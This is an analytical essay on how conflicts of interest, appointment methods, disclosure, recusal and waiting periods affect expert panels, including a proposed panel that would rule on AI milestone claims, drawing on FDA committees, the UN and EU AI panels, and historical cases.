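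People find it hard to discount biased advice even when they want to. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

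Cain points out a flaw in the coin experiment. The students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth by accident. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, though individual guesses were further off. The drop in estimators' pay also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A second experiment with 261 people used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had detailed information about each house, and pairs stayed together for four rounds, so an adviser could lose an estimator's trust. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and about $255,000 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure again reduced estimators' earnings.

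Later work has mostly examined when disclosing a conflict of interest leads advisers to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of the exaggeration and of advisers' sense of moral licence. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reports more evidence of the effect from a study of advisers' reputations. Other laboratories found that disclosure helped, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms removed the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. This is plausible, since a scientist who consults for a company usually believes what she says. But Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

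### Votes on drug committees

Outside experts on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committees are closer to a panel of professors than students guessing at coins for a few dollars are. The committees vote in public on whether a drug is safe and effective, and members have to report their financial interests. An expert with a conflict of interest can sometimes still vote under a waiver.

The committee's votes on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors at a 2005 meeting looked like a clear case of bias. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

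*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, analysed 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. The researchers worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting participant had declared a conflict. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. The recount never reversed a result, although a reversal would have supported the group's position on disclosure.

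In a comparison of individual votes within each meeting, members with ties to the drug's maker, known as the sponsor, were no more likely to vote in its favor than members without ties, although only 11 meetings could be used. Members with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. If financial ties simply led members to favor the companies they were tied to, these members should have been less likely to vote for the sponsor.

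Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years, separating members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. For members tied to both, the figure was 1.16, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest effect was among people who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, whose odds were 4.97 times as high. If 60 percent of members without ties vote yes, these odds correspond to yes votes from about 69 percent of members tied only to the sponsor, 64 percent of those tied to both, and 88 percent of those on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

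According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Memorial Fund's press release about the study, members with no ties to competitors were more likely to vote for the sponsor if they owned part of it or were its paid speakers. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Two earlier studies mentioned in the release, one of them commissioned by the FDA, found no significant relationship between financial ties and votes.

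These results don't establish that ties to several companies cancel out, because 1.49 and 1.16 are fairly close, and one being statistically significant while the other isn't does not show that they differ from each other. The advisory board result is stronger evidence that close, exclusive relationships matter, though companies may also keep their most committed supporters on their boards.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether financial ties affect committee members' votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Unlike committee members, speakers choose to attend, and a company can help its supporters attend. A milestone panel that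 invites public comments would probably hear from a similarly skewed group.

### Medical guidelines

The experts who write medical treatment guidelines often have ties to the companies that make the treatments. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed research on guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Across all four types of document, favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common when there were financial conflicts of interest (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If half of the documents without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63 percent of those with conflicts would.

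*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* notes that the estimate for guidelines alone was also 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, which includes no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between the documents could explain the association. For example, authors with industry ties might write more often about diseases that have better drugs.

Undisclosed conflicts probably push the figure down. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 53 percent of the 254 authors who worked on 45 Danish guidelines had conflicts, but only one guideline included a conflict of interest statement. A study that relies on what authors disclose will count many conflicted authors as independent, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

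### Interests other than money

Nearly all of this research is about money, mostly from drug companies. But an expert may have other interests in the answer. She may have said for years that a milestone is close or far off, hope for a job at the claimant, compete with its scientists for credit, or belong to a field that would look foolish if the answer were yes. For example, a panel that accepted the "AGI era" would have embarrassed a sceptic like Gary Marcus, but he could still have been right about GPT-6 Astra.

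Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study that measured a non-financial interest. Guidelines on breast cancer were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening if their authors included a radiologist, the specialist who reads the scans. The study compared only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect radiologists' better understanding of screening rather than loyalty to their specialty. Nejstgaard and colleagues concluded that it is uncertain whether non-financial interests affect recommendations.

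The evidence on rivalry is hardly better. The closest finding is about FDA panel members with ties to competitors, and it was the opposite of the hostility one might expect from rivals. But those members had money from a competing company and were not necessarily racing the sponsor to a discovery.

Experts' desire to look right can also distort their advice. Krishna and Morgan describe a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts care only about their reputation for accuracy. When they speak in turn, later experts may ignore what they know and follow earlier ones to avoid being wrong alone. This would affect even a panel with no financial ties, especially if its most famous member spoke first.

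An expert's hope of a future job is the hardest interest to detect, because there may be no payment or contract to declare. Panel members must report interests they are currently negotiating on the FDA's form, which would include an actual job offer. The same form would not reveal that an AI researcher expects to apply for a job with the claimant next year.

### Whether ties cause opinions or follow them

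Companies look for consultants who know the subject and, presumably, like the product. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on the FDA's committees, noted that the qualifications the FDA looks for in its experts often lead to financial ties as well. So a consultant who votes for a drug may have favoured it before the company hired her, in which case she would have voted the same way without the money.

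The coin and house experiments answer this objection because the experimenters decided at random who had a conflict. Students who stood to gain from high guesses had no prior tendency to value the coins more highly. But the setting was artificial, because the advisers profited directly from someone else's mistake within the hour, whereas a drug committee member with a consulting contract is not paid for each vote.

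The FDA studies answer only part of the objection. Public Citizen's researchers compared people at the same meeting who had heard the same evidence, so differences between drugs cannot explain the results, though differences between people still can. The result for competitors even suggests this, since someone who works with any drug company may be more optimistic about drugs. Pham-Kanter's results fit that explanation less well, because general optimism should also show up among members with ties to several companies, and she found no clear sign of it. But her results fit well with a company choosing advisers who already believe in its particular drug. The guideline studies are even weaker on this point because they mostly compare different documents about different treatments.

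To learn whether financial ties change experts' judgments or tend to go to experts who already favour the claimant, researchers would need to follow the same experts before and after a tie began. The answer matters less when choosing a panel, because a member who already believes in the claimant's product leans towards yes whether or not the claimant pays her. It matters more for remedies, because selling her shares or ending a contract would remove only the part of her bias that the money caused.

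### AI evaluators

AI companies increasingly bring in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or review their claims. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how these evaluators depend on the companies. Evaluations usually happen only when a company agrees to them or pays for them. The company holds the data and largely decides what outsiders test and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators positions inside their laboratories, with access much like an employee's.

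Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on these terms will serve the companies. Their paper is about how to design the institutions and does not measure whether evaluators that depend on a company judge its models more kindly. The closest measured comparison is the FDA drug committees, but a professor on one of those committees rarely has as much to lose from one vote as an evaluator that can lose access to a company's models after an unwelcome report.

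A direct test would not be hard to design. A neutral body could give the same test records to evaluators who work for the claimant and to others who don't, and ask both groups whether the model had crossed a threshold. To deal with the objection about beliefs, it would have to choose at random which evaluators work for the claimant. Companies that prefer to choose their own evaluators might refuse.

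## Choosing the members

The people who know most about frontier AI have usually worked for the companies that build it, taken research money from them, or competed with them. A charter that excludes everyone with such ties may exclude the people most likely to notice that a claimant chose a test harness that favored its system or left out a test that would have weakened its claim.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise regulators on the most capable models. Before the EU appointed the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in a letter to the European Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks. The council concluded that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and had to keep experts with conflicts off the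 panel entirely. It expected no shortage of candidates, because European governments already fund excellent academics. It suggested that, if there were a shortage, experts with conflicts could sit on a separate advisory forum.

A year later Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, took the other side in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He argued that the best people in AI often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, but that this need not matter if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. Simple arithmetic shows roughly when he is right.

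### What independent members are worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose a question has one correct answer, each member of a group is more likely than not to get it right, and the members make mistakes independently. Then a majority vote is more reliable than any single member, and becomes more reliable as the group grows.

If five members each have a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 0.309. The chance is 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With eleven such members, it would be right 92 percent of the time.

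Members of a real panel rarely judge independently, even if they vote in secret and never discuss the case. They read the same evidence and learned the same methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists both among the common causes that make people err together. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels depend on a single shared body of evidence. On a milestone panel, most of that evidence would come from the party claiming the milestone.

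If all five members follow one shared source together half the time, and the source is also right 70 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 84 to about 77 percent. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a version in which each member separately either follows the source or thinks alone. If each follows it half the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. Accuracy is slightly lower in this version because even two members copying the source make the majority more likely to agree with it.

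Adding members does not solve the problem of a shared source. In Karge's model, if members who are right 70 percent of the time follow the source more than about 29 percent of the time, the majority of any very large panel will be wrong whenever the source is wrong. The panel is then only as accurate as the source, which is no more accurate than a single member.

Members who always vote the same way can make a panel wrong more often than right. Suppose a five-member panel decides by simple majority, the claimant has not reached the milestone, and two members will vote yes whatever the evidence. The panel correctly rules no only if the other three all vote no. If each of them is independently right 70 percent of the time, that happens about 34 percent of the time, so the panel wrongly rules yes about 66 percent of the time.

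Few experts are that stubborn. The table below also uses the odds that Pham-Kanter found for drug committee members tied only to a drug's maker, and for those who sat only on the maker's advisory boards. The other three members have no ties and are right 70 percent of the time.

| Who holds the other two seats | Panel says yes when the milestone has not been reached | Panel says yes when it has |
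|---|---|---|
| Members like the other three | 16% | 84% |
| Experts tied only to the claimant | 21% | 88% |
| Experts on the claimant's advisory board and no rival's | 40% | 94% |
| People who always vote yes | 66% | 97% |
| Experts from a neighbouring field, no ties, right 60% of the time | 22% | 78% |

On these figures, Zenner is right about ordinary ties. Two experts with a tie to the claimant make both wrong and correct yeses somewhat more likely, and they do better than outsiders who have no tie but know less. He would be wrong about people who have worked closely only with the claimant. If a wrong yes could lead to the release of a dangerous model, even the increase in its probability from 16 to 21 percent may be too much.

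The example ignores that real members differ in skill and talk to each other. One member who finds a fatal error in a proof can persuade the other four, which a count of separate votes would not capture. The 70 percent is also an average, and when the evidence is misleading, most of the panel may be wrong at once. Most importantly, the theorem requires a correct answer, so "right 70 percent of the time" has no meaning if the charter has not defined the milestone.

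### Who appoints, and who can tilt the result

A biased appointer does not need to put pressure on anyone. It is enough to know what the candidates think and choose accordingly.

| Method | Who puts names forward | Who chooses | Who can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing roster (WHO emergency committees) | Mostly WHO's own roster, with at least one nominee of the affected country | The Director-General | The Director-General, who also makes the final decision |
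| Government nomination (IPCC authors) | Governments | A bureau that governments elect | Governments, by leaving critics off their lists, and the bureau |
| Open call (UN panel on AI) | The candidates themselves, and governments | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints it | The Secretary-General and the officials who screen applicants |
| Open call with quotas (EU scientific panel) | The candidates themselves | The European Commission | The Commission, and the member states that obtained the quotas |
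| One member per side (arbitration) | Each party | Each party picks one member, then those two or an institution pick a chair | Whoever picks the chair |

WHO's method is the fastest, since the experts are already on the list when an outbreak starts. But an official who would rather not declare an emergency can pick cautious experts. The IPCC's method spreads the power of selection across many governments, and each author writes only a small part of a very long report. A five-member panel could not balance countries and disciplines in the same way. IPCC assessments also take six or seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and a company would not wait that long for a ruling.

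An open call leaves much of the choice to whoever reviews the applications, as the UN's panel on AI shows. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite applications, and recommend 40 people, balanced by region and gender. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a larger role in nominations, but richer countries opposed this, and the Assembly settled on "due consideration" for names that governments put forward.

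The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. About one applicant in 65 got a seat.

The Secretary-General announced the names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later by 117 votes to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine had serious reservations about one member, a Russian nominee whom its delegate linked to the management of a state-owned bank, but it could not vote on that nominee separately and abstained. The United States voted against and complained that the selection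 had not been transparent. The vote gave the panel political backing, but officials had already chosen the members.

The Assembly also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This stops one company from filling the panel but does not limit the industry's share. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Besides the members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the United Nations lists one each from Meta and Salesforce. This may be tolerable on a panel that writes reports, but a Microsoft employee could hardly have judged impartially whether OpenAI had reached AGI under the 2025 agreement.

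The EU's rules are stricter about current ties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applied the ban from the day of application. Candidates had to declare ties from the previous five years, but those ties did not disqualify them. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is a member. The call also required a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models' capabilities, cyberattacks, or measuring the computing power used in training.

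National quotas also affected who was chosen. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, was to have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates applied, and people from these countries had to fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats. According to Zenner, member states pressed the Commission to include the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to work on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to look for the best researchers anywhere.

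The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. By nationality, 49 of the 60 people on its list of members come from the countries with quotas, one more than the minimum. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from elsewhere, so it might well have recruited more of them without the rule. The list of names is not enough to judge whether the quotas lowered the panel's quality.

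A panel of 60 can still have a narrow range of backgrounds. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members work or have worked at one of its research centres, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the panel nominated as chair. People with these ties are more likely to share assumptions than people who have never met, though this doesn't suggest that they would vote together. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU one, so neither panel could give an entirely independent second opinion on the other's ruling.

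The Commission can also influence the outcome when it assigns the panel's work, in consultation with the chair. It may appoint one member to lead each task and two to contribute, and a company hoping for a favourable opinion would care more about those three people than about the other 57. Members can start some work themselves, including alerts about dangerous models.

Arbitration builds trust between two parties better than any of the official methods because each party appoints a panel member. But if the two appointees simply vote for their own sides, their votes cancel out and the chair decides alone. If the chair is right 70 percent of the time, so is the panel. Adding two neutral members who are as accurate as the chair and err independently raises that to 78 percent. The appointees can still be useful if they are moderate, since Krishna and Morgan showed that advisers with opposite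 biases can expose each other's exaggerations. The arrangement suits a payment between two companies, but it would be a poor way to judge a safety threshold, because the people at risk are not a party and could not appoint anyone.

### Rivals as judges

Competitors have the knowledge to find faults and a reason to look for them. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree, and set up the Board of Longitude, in effect a milestone panel, to judge the attempts.

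The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that could keep the home port's time at sea. A navigator could compare that time with local time, found from the sun, to work out how far east or west the ship had travelled. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne favoured the main alternative, the lunar method, which was to measure the Moon's distance from certain stars and look up the time in astronomical tables.

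On a trial voyage to Barbados in 1764, Harrison's watch was wrong by about 39 seconds after 47 days, about a third of the two minutes (half a degree of longitude) that Parliament allowed. Maskelyne had gone to Barbados to test the lunar method and to help make the observations that would determine the watch's error. Harrison's son objected that Maskelyne was a competitor.

In 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the Board. The same year, Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only after showing that others could make such watches. Maskelyne tested the watch at Greenwich for about ten months in 1766 and 1767, and reported that a navigator could not rely on it to keep longitude within one degree over a six-week voyage. Harrison accused him of mishandling the watch and misjudging its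 performance. The Board never awarded the full prize, and in 1773, after Harrison had appealed to the King, Parliament voted him £8,750.

Maskelyne ran the test of Harrison's timekeeper, judged it, and favoured the competing method, so Harrison could dismiss any bad result as a rival's work. Maskelyne may still have been fair. He published his readings, and few people in Britain were as well qualified to check a timekeeper against the stars. He was mainly defending a method he had worked on and believed in, rather than a financial interest. But the same readings would have been harder to dismiss if a neutral astronomer had been in charge.

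Rivals have successfully checked each other before. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. The comparison is imperfect because a milestone claim usually opens only one company to inspection, and the evidence calls for judgment, whereas inspectors could count missiles.

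An AI company's competitors may also want a panel to accept its claim to general intelligence, because investors might then value the whole industry more highly. The drug committee members with ties to competitors were, if anything, more favorable to the sponsor. A panel can get most of the benefit of competitors' knowledge by letting them submit written criticisms and propose tests, and letting the claimant reply. Competitors do not need a vote, and they should not run the deciding test.

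### A small body with mixed backgrounds

An October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues includes a term sheet for an independent body of five to seven people. One would come from AI safety research, one from public health or another field with long practice in holding people to account, and one from institutional investment. The others would come from law or supervision, and from a sector that uses AI, such as hospitals or banks. The members would choose their own chair. No laboratory or fund under judgment could have a seat. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them.

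Members would be well protected once appointed, because neither a laboratory nor a government could dismiss them for an unwelcome judgment. But the term sheet does not specify who appoints the first members or fills vacancies, so the founders could shape the panel's judgments for years. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in such reviews becoming common.

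The investor's seat would be hard to fill. According to the paper itself, the largest funds own shares in nearly every large company, so experienced institutional investors with no stake in an AI company would be rare. The member from a hospital or bank may depend on an AI laboratory's models at work.

The body would review companies' public answers to questions such as who can stop the release of a model, rather than rule on technical milestones. It would judge whether each answer contains a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A public health specialist or a lawyer can do that well. If the same five people had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, four of them would probably defer to the safety researcher, and the panel would come close to relying on one person's judgment. Its mix of backgrounds would make it look more independent than it was.

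### Outsiders, retired experts and the public

A milestone panel could borrow the idea of mixed backgrounds but choose members whose skills match the question. Many of the hard points in the Astra dispute, such as the choice of harness, concerned measurement, which a statistician or someone who designs professional exams may understand better than an engineer who trains models. Britain's Royal Mint has long relied on experts from a related field. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders have tested its coins for more than seven centuries, and today the testers are a jury of goldsmiths.

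Such outsiders have less to gain from AI companies, though their university departments may still receive money from those companies, but they are easier to mislead about how models work. In the table above, two members with no ties who are right 60 percent of the time carry about the same risk of a wrong yes as two experts tied to the claimant, but they are more likely to miss a real milestone. They are the better choice when the available specialists have close and exclusive ties, or when the question depends on something the outsiders know well.

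Retired researchers have fewer reasons to please a future employer, but they may still hold shares from their old job and feel loyal to former colleagues. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly in a field where models can go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within six months. Zenner warned against "a panel of retirees" and wanted members in their twenties and thirties who work on current models. Younger researchers, however, have most of their careers ahead of them and the most to lose by offending a possible employer. A retired expert seems better suited to chairing the panel, where judgment and a secure reputation matter more than familiarity with the latest model. Sweden's misconduct board reserves its chair for a serving or former judge.

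Members of the public have the weakest case for a vote on technical questions. The jury theorem implies that when members are each wrong more often than not, a majority vote is even less accurate than a single member. Five members who are each right 45 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 41 percent of the time. Members of the public would also have to rely on experts from the two sides, and people in Cain's experiments did not discount biased advice enough, even after a warning.

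People without technical expertise can help judge milestones that depend on ordinary experience. OpenAI's Charter, for example, defines AGI partly by performance at economically valuable work, and an accountant or a nurse can judge whether a system's output would be acceptable in their job, even if they cannot explain how the system produced it. A panel can ask such people to grade samples without telling them which came from a machine, then leave the ruling to members who understand how the claimant chose the tasks.

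## Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

Most charters admit some experts with ties to a claimant, on conditions that range from filling in a confidential form to selling shares.

### Private declarations

Under the mildest rule, a candidate discloses her interests privately to the appointing body. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) takes this approach. It governs the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies that sets up study panels with experts nominated by its members. Before nominating someone, an academy considers whether the candidate or her employer could profit from the panel's conclusions, whether she has taken positions that cast doubt on her respect for other views, and whether anyone has accused her of unprofessional conduct. The academy does not have to send its answers to the partnership. The candidate signs a short statement that she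 has no unacceptable conflicts. The partnership rejected fixed rules because the most competent people often hold several positions, and a tie that would be unacceptable on one panel may bring useful knowledge to another.

When a candidate discloses her ties on a private form, the appointing body can turn her down because of them. But the form includes only the ties she remembers and admits, and rivals and journalists can't see it to point out what she omitted. The people who read it may also want her on the panel, since the academy that checks the candidate in this system also proposes her.

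The 2009 influenza pandemic showed how badly private declarations of interest can serve even an honest panel. A new virus appeared in Mexico and the United States that April, and WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, convened the first emergency committee under the current regulations. On 11 June WHO declared a pandemic by moving to the highest of its six phases. Several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect on such a declaration, so the committee was in effect advising on a milestone that triggered payments. Its members had declared their interests to WHO, but WHO kept their names secret, saying that this protected them from outside pressure.

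The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic was milder than many had feared, and governments had large stocks of unused vaccine. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and drugs had taken money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which both sold influenza drugs. WHO had not published those interests with the guidance. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions. Outsiders could not judge that because the members of the emergency committee that advised her were still anonymous.

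WHO published the committee members' names in August 2010, when it declared the emergency over. Several had links to vaccine or drug companies, including consulting work and research funding for their laboratories, and WHO had decided that none of these ties disqualified them.

A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance, and noted that WHO's critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on a decision. But it faulted WHO for not disclosing its advisers' interests openly and in time. The reviewers thought secrecy might suit a committee that meets once, but not one that serves for many months. They recommended that WHO publish members' names and interests when it appoints them, and set clearer standards for which interests disqualify someone.

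Since 2013, WHO has named the members of its emergency committees, starting with the committee on the MERS coronavirus. Amended regulations, in force since September 2025, also require the Director-General to tell member countries who sat on each committee.

The review could not rule out that ties had influenced someone's advice, because such bias leaves no documents. It did establish that WHO could not answer the accusation while the names were secret. WHO's worry about pressure was reasonable, and a company with billions at stake might well lobby the members of a milestone panel. A panel that sits for only a few weeks could reduce the risk by publishing names and interests only when it rules, as long as both parties to a contract know them from the start.

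The IPCC had no conflict of interest policy until 2011. It had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the resulting row led the UN and the IPCC to ask the InterAcademy Council for a review. In August 2010 the council recommended a rigorous policy covering the IPCC's leaders, authors and review editors. Under the policy the IPCC adopted, a conflict is a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Strong opinions, past interests that can no longer affect behaviour and the mere possibility of applying for a job do not count, but a pending job application does. Disclosure forms stay confidential, and a standing committee deals with hard cases. People with a conflict that cannot be resolved may take part only if they can make a unique contribution and the IPCC can manage the conflict.

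### Public declarations

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare how openly three bodies handle their experts' declarations. The IPCC is the least open because its forms are confidential, the European Medicines Agency is the most open because it has a searchable database of declarations, and WHO is in between.

A public declaration lets anyone who knows of an unlisted tie report it. It can also show exactly how someone stands to gain. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models for laboratories and governments. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, such as standards for security testing, and notes that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind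 the paper's rankings. RAND, the research organisation that handled the review, gave the statement to the peer reviewers before they started and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the authors with conflicts.

That is more useful to a reader than "the author consults for industry", but someone still has to decide which interests belong in the statement. Another author works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, an affiliation that appears on the title page but not in the statement.

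A panel member who declares an interest still keeps her seat and her vote. The experiments in which students guessed the value of coins in jars suggest that disclosure may even lead a biased adviser to exaggerate more. Disclosure probably does more good when readers have time to examine the method, as RAND's reviewers did and the students did not.

### Speaking without a vote, and recusal

On the panels that write their treatment guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant interest join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Ties to a company count as a relevant interest if it makes a product under discussion or a competing one (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

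Letting a member with a conflict of interest join deliberations without voting keeps her knowledge and removes the risk that her vote decides a close case. But she can still influence several votes, because the others may trust the member who knows a claimant's system best. A panel can limit this by hearing from her as a witness, on the record, and then deliberating without her.

A fully recused panelist stays out of the discussion as well as the vote. Full recusal might have helped the IPCC in May 2011, when it published a report on renewable energy and announced that renewables could supply close to 80 percent of the world's energy by 2050. That figure came from the most optimistic of the four scenarios the report examined closely, and a Greenpeace employee who had helped produce that scenario was a lead author of the chapter assessing it. Critics objected within weeks. He may not have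 swayed the chapter's other authors, but they could have assessed the scenario without him.

Recusal works only if someone notices the conflict, and usually the member has to raise it. It also shrinks the panel unless someone fills the empty seat. If the two experts with ties in the earlier five-member example step aside and nobody replaces them, the remaining three will wrongly say yes about 22 percent of the time. If the two are ordinary consultants, the risk is about the same when they vote, at 21 percent, and recusal lowers the chance of recognising a real milestone from 88 to 78 percent. If they sit on the claimant's advisory board, recusal helps much more, cutting the risk of a wrong yes from 40 percent to 22. Replacing them with equally able people without ties lowers the risk to 16 percent in both cases, so a charter should name alternates when it names members.

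### Exclusion, waivers, waiting periods and divestment

Excluding a conflicted expert keeps her from voting or speaking in deliberations and removes any doubt about her conduct, but the panel also loses her knowledge. When the UN was designing its AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended appointing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Under that rule, the panel's members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft could not have been appointed.

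Under US law, an expert may not advise the FDA on a matter that affects her financial interests unless the official who appointed her grants a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. In 2007 Congress decided that the FDA was granting too many waivers, so it capped the number and required the agency to publish each one before the meeting. FDA guidance from 2008 generally ruled out a waiver for anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. Congress dropped the cap in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill panel seats.

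The published waivers let outsiders see the agency's reasoning, which neither the IPCC nor the InterAcademy Partnership offers. Their weakness is that the agency judges how badly it needs an expert it has already chosen. A dollar limit can also miss the worst cases. Pham-Kanter found the largest effect among people who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor, and such a post might pay well under $50,000. A charter that allows waivers could require someone other than the appointer to grant them, and could rule them out for anyone whose only ties are to the claimant.

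A waiting period excludes people for a set time after a tie ends, because loyalty and shared assumptions don't end with the job. The drawback in AI is that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI two years before GPT-6 Astra came out left in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A shorter wait with a longer period of declarations might work better. The European Commission went further for its scientific panel, requiring five years of declarations and no wait.

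Waiting periods can also apply after the ruling, barring members from taking a job with an interested party for a year or two. This is the only tool that directly addresses a member's hope of being hired, which she may not have admitted even to herself. But it would deter the younger researchers Zenner wanted, unless the panel paid them enough to compensate.

Divestment lets a member serve on the panel without a financial interest, by selling her shares or ending her contract before she starts. This works for shares that trade on an exchange, but employees of private AI companies often cannot sell when they like. Selling also doesn't change any belief she already had in the company.

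### What the UN panel's members must declare

The UN's scientific panel on AI relies almost entirely on declarations. An early draft of its founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The UN General Assembly's final text made disclosure compulsory at nomination and throughout the three-year term, and dropped those three adjectives. Members must report financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. The resolution does not require the declarations to be published, and it sets no recusal rule or waiting period.

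The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University published their criticism on 8 July. The report named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding or include declarations of interest by individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They wanted the panel to publish every member's declaration and set up a standing conflict committee with recusal rules. They also wanted governments to pool their contributions so that no country's money could be matched to a particular report.

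The article discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. If anything, that would give her a reason to want the panel to succeed.

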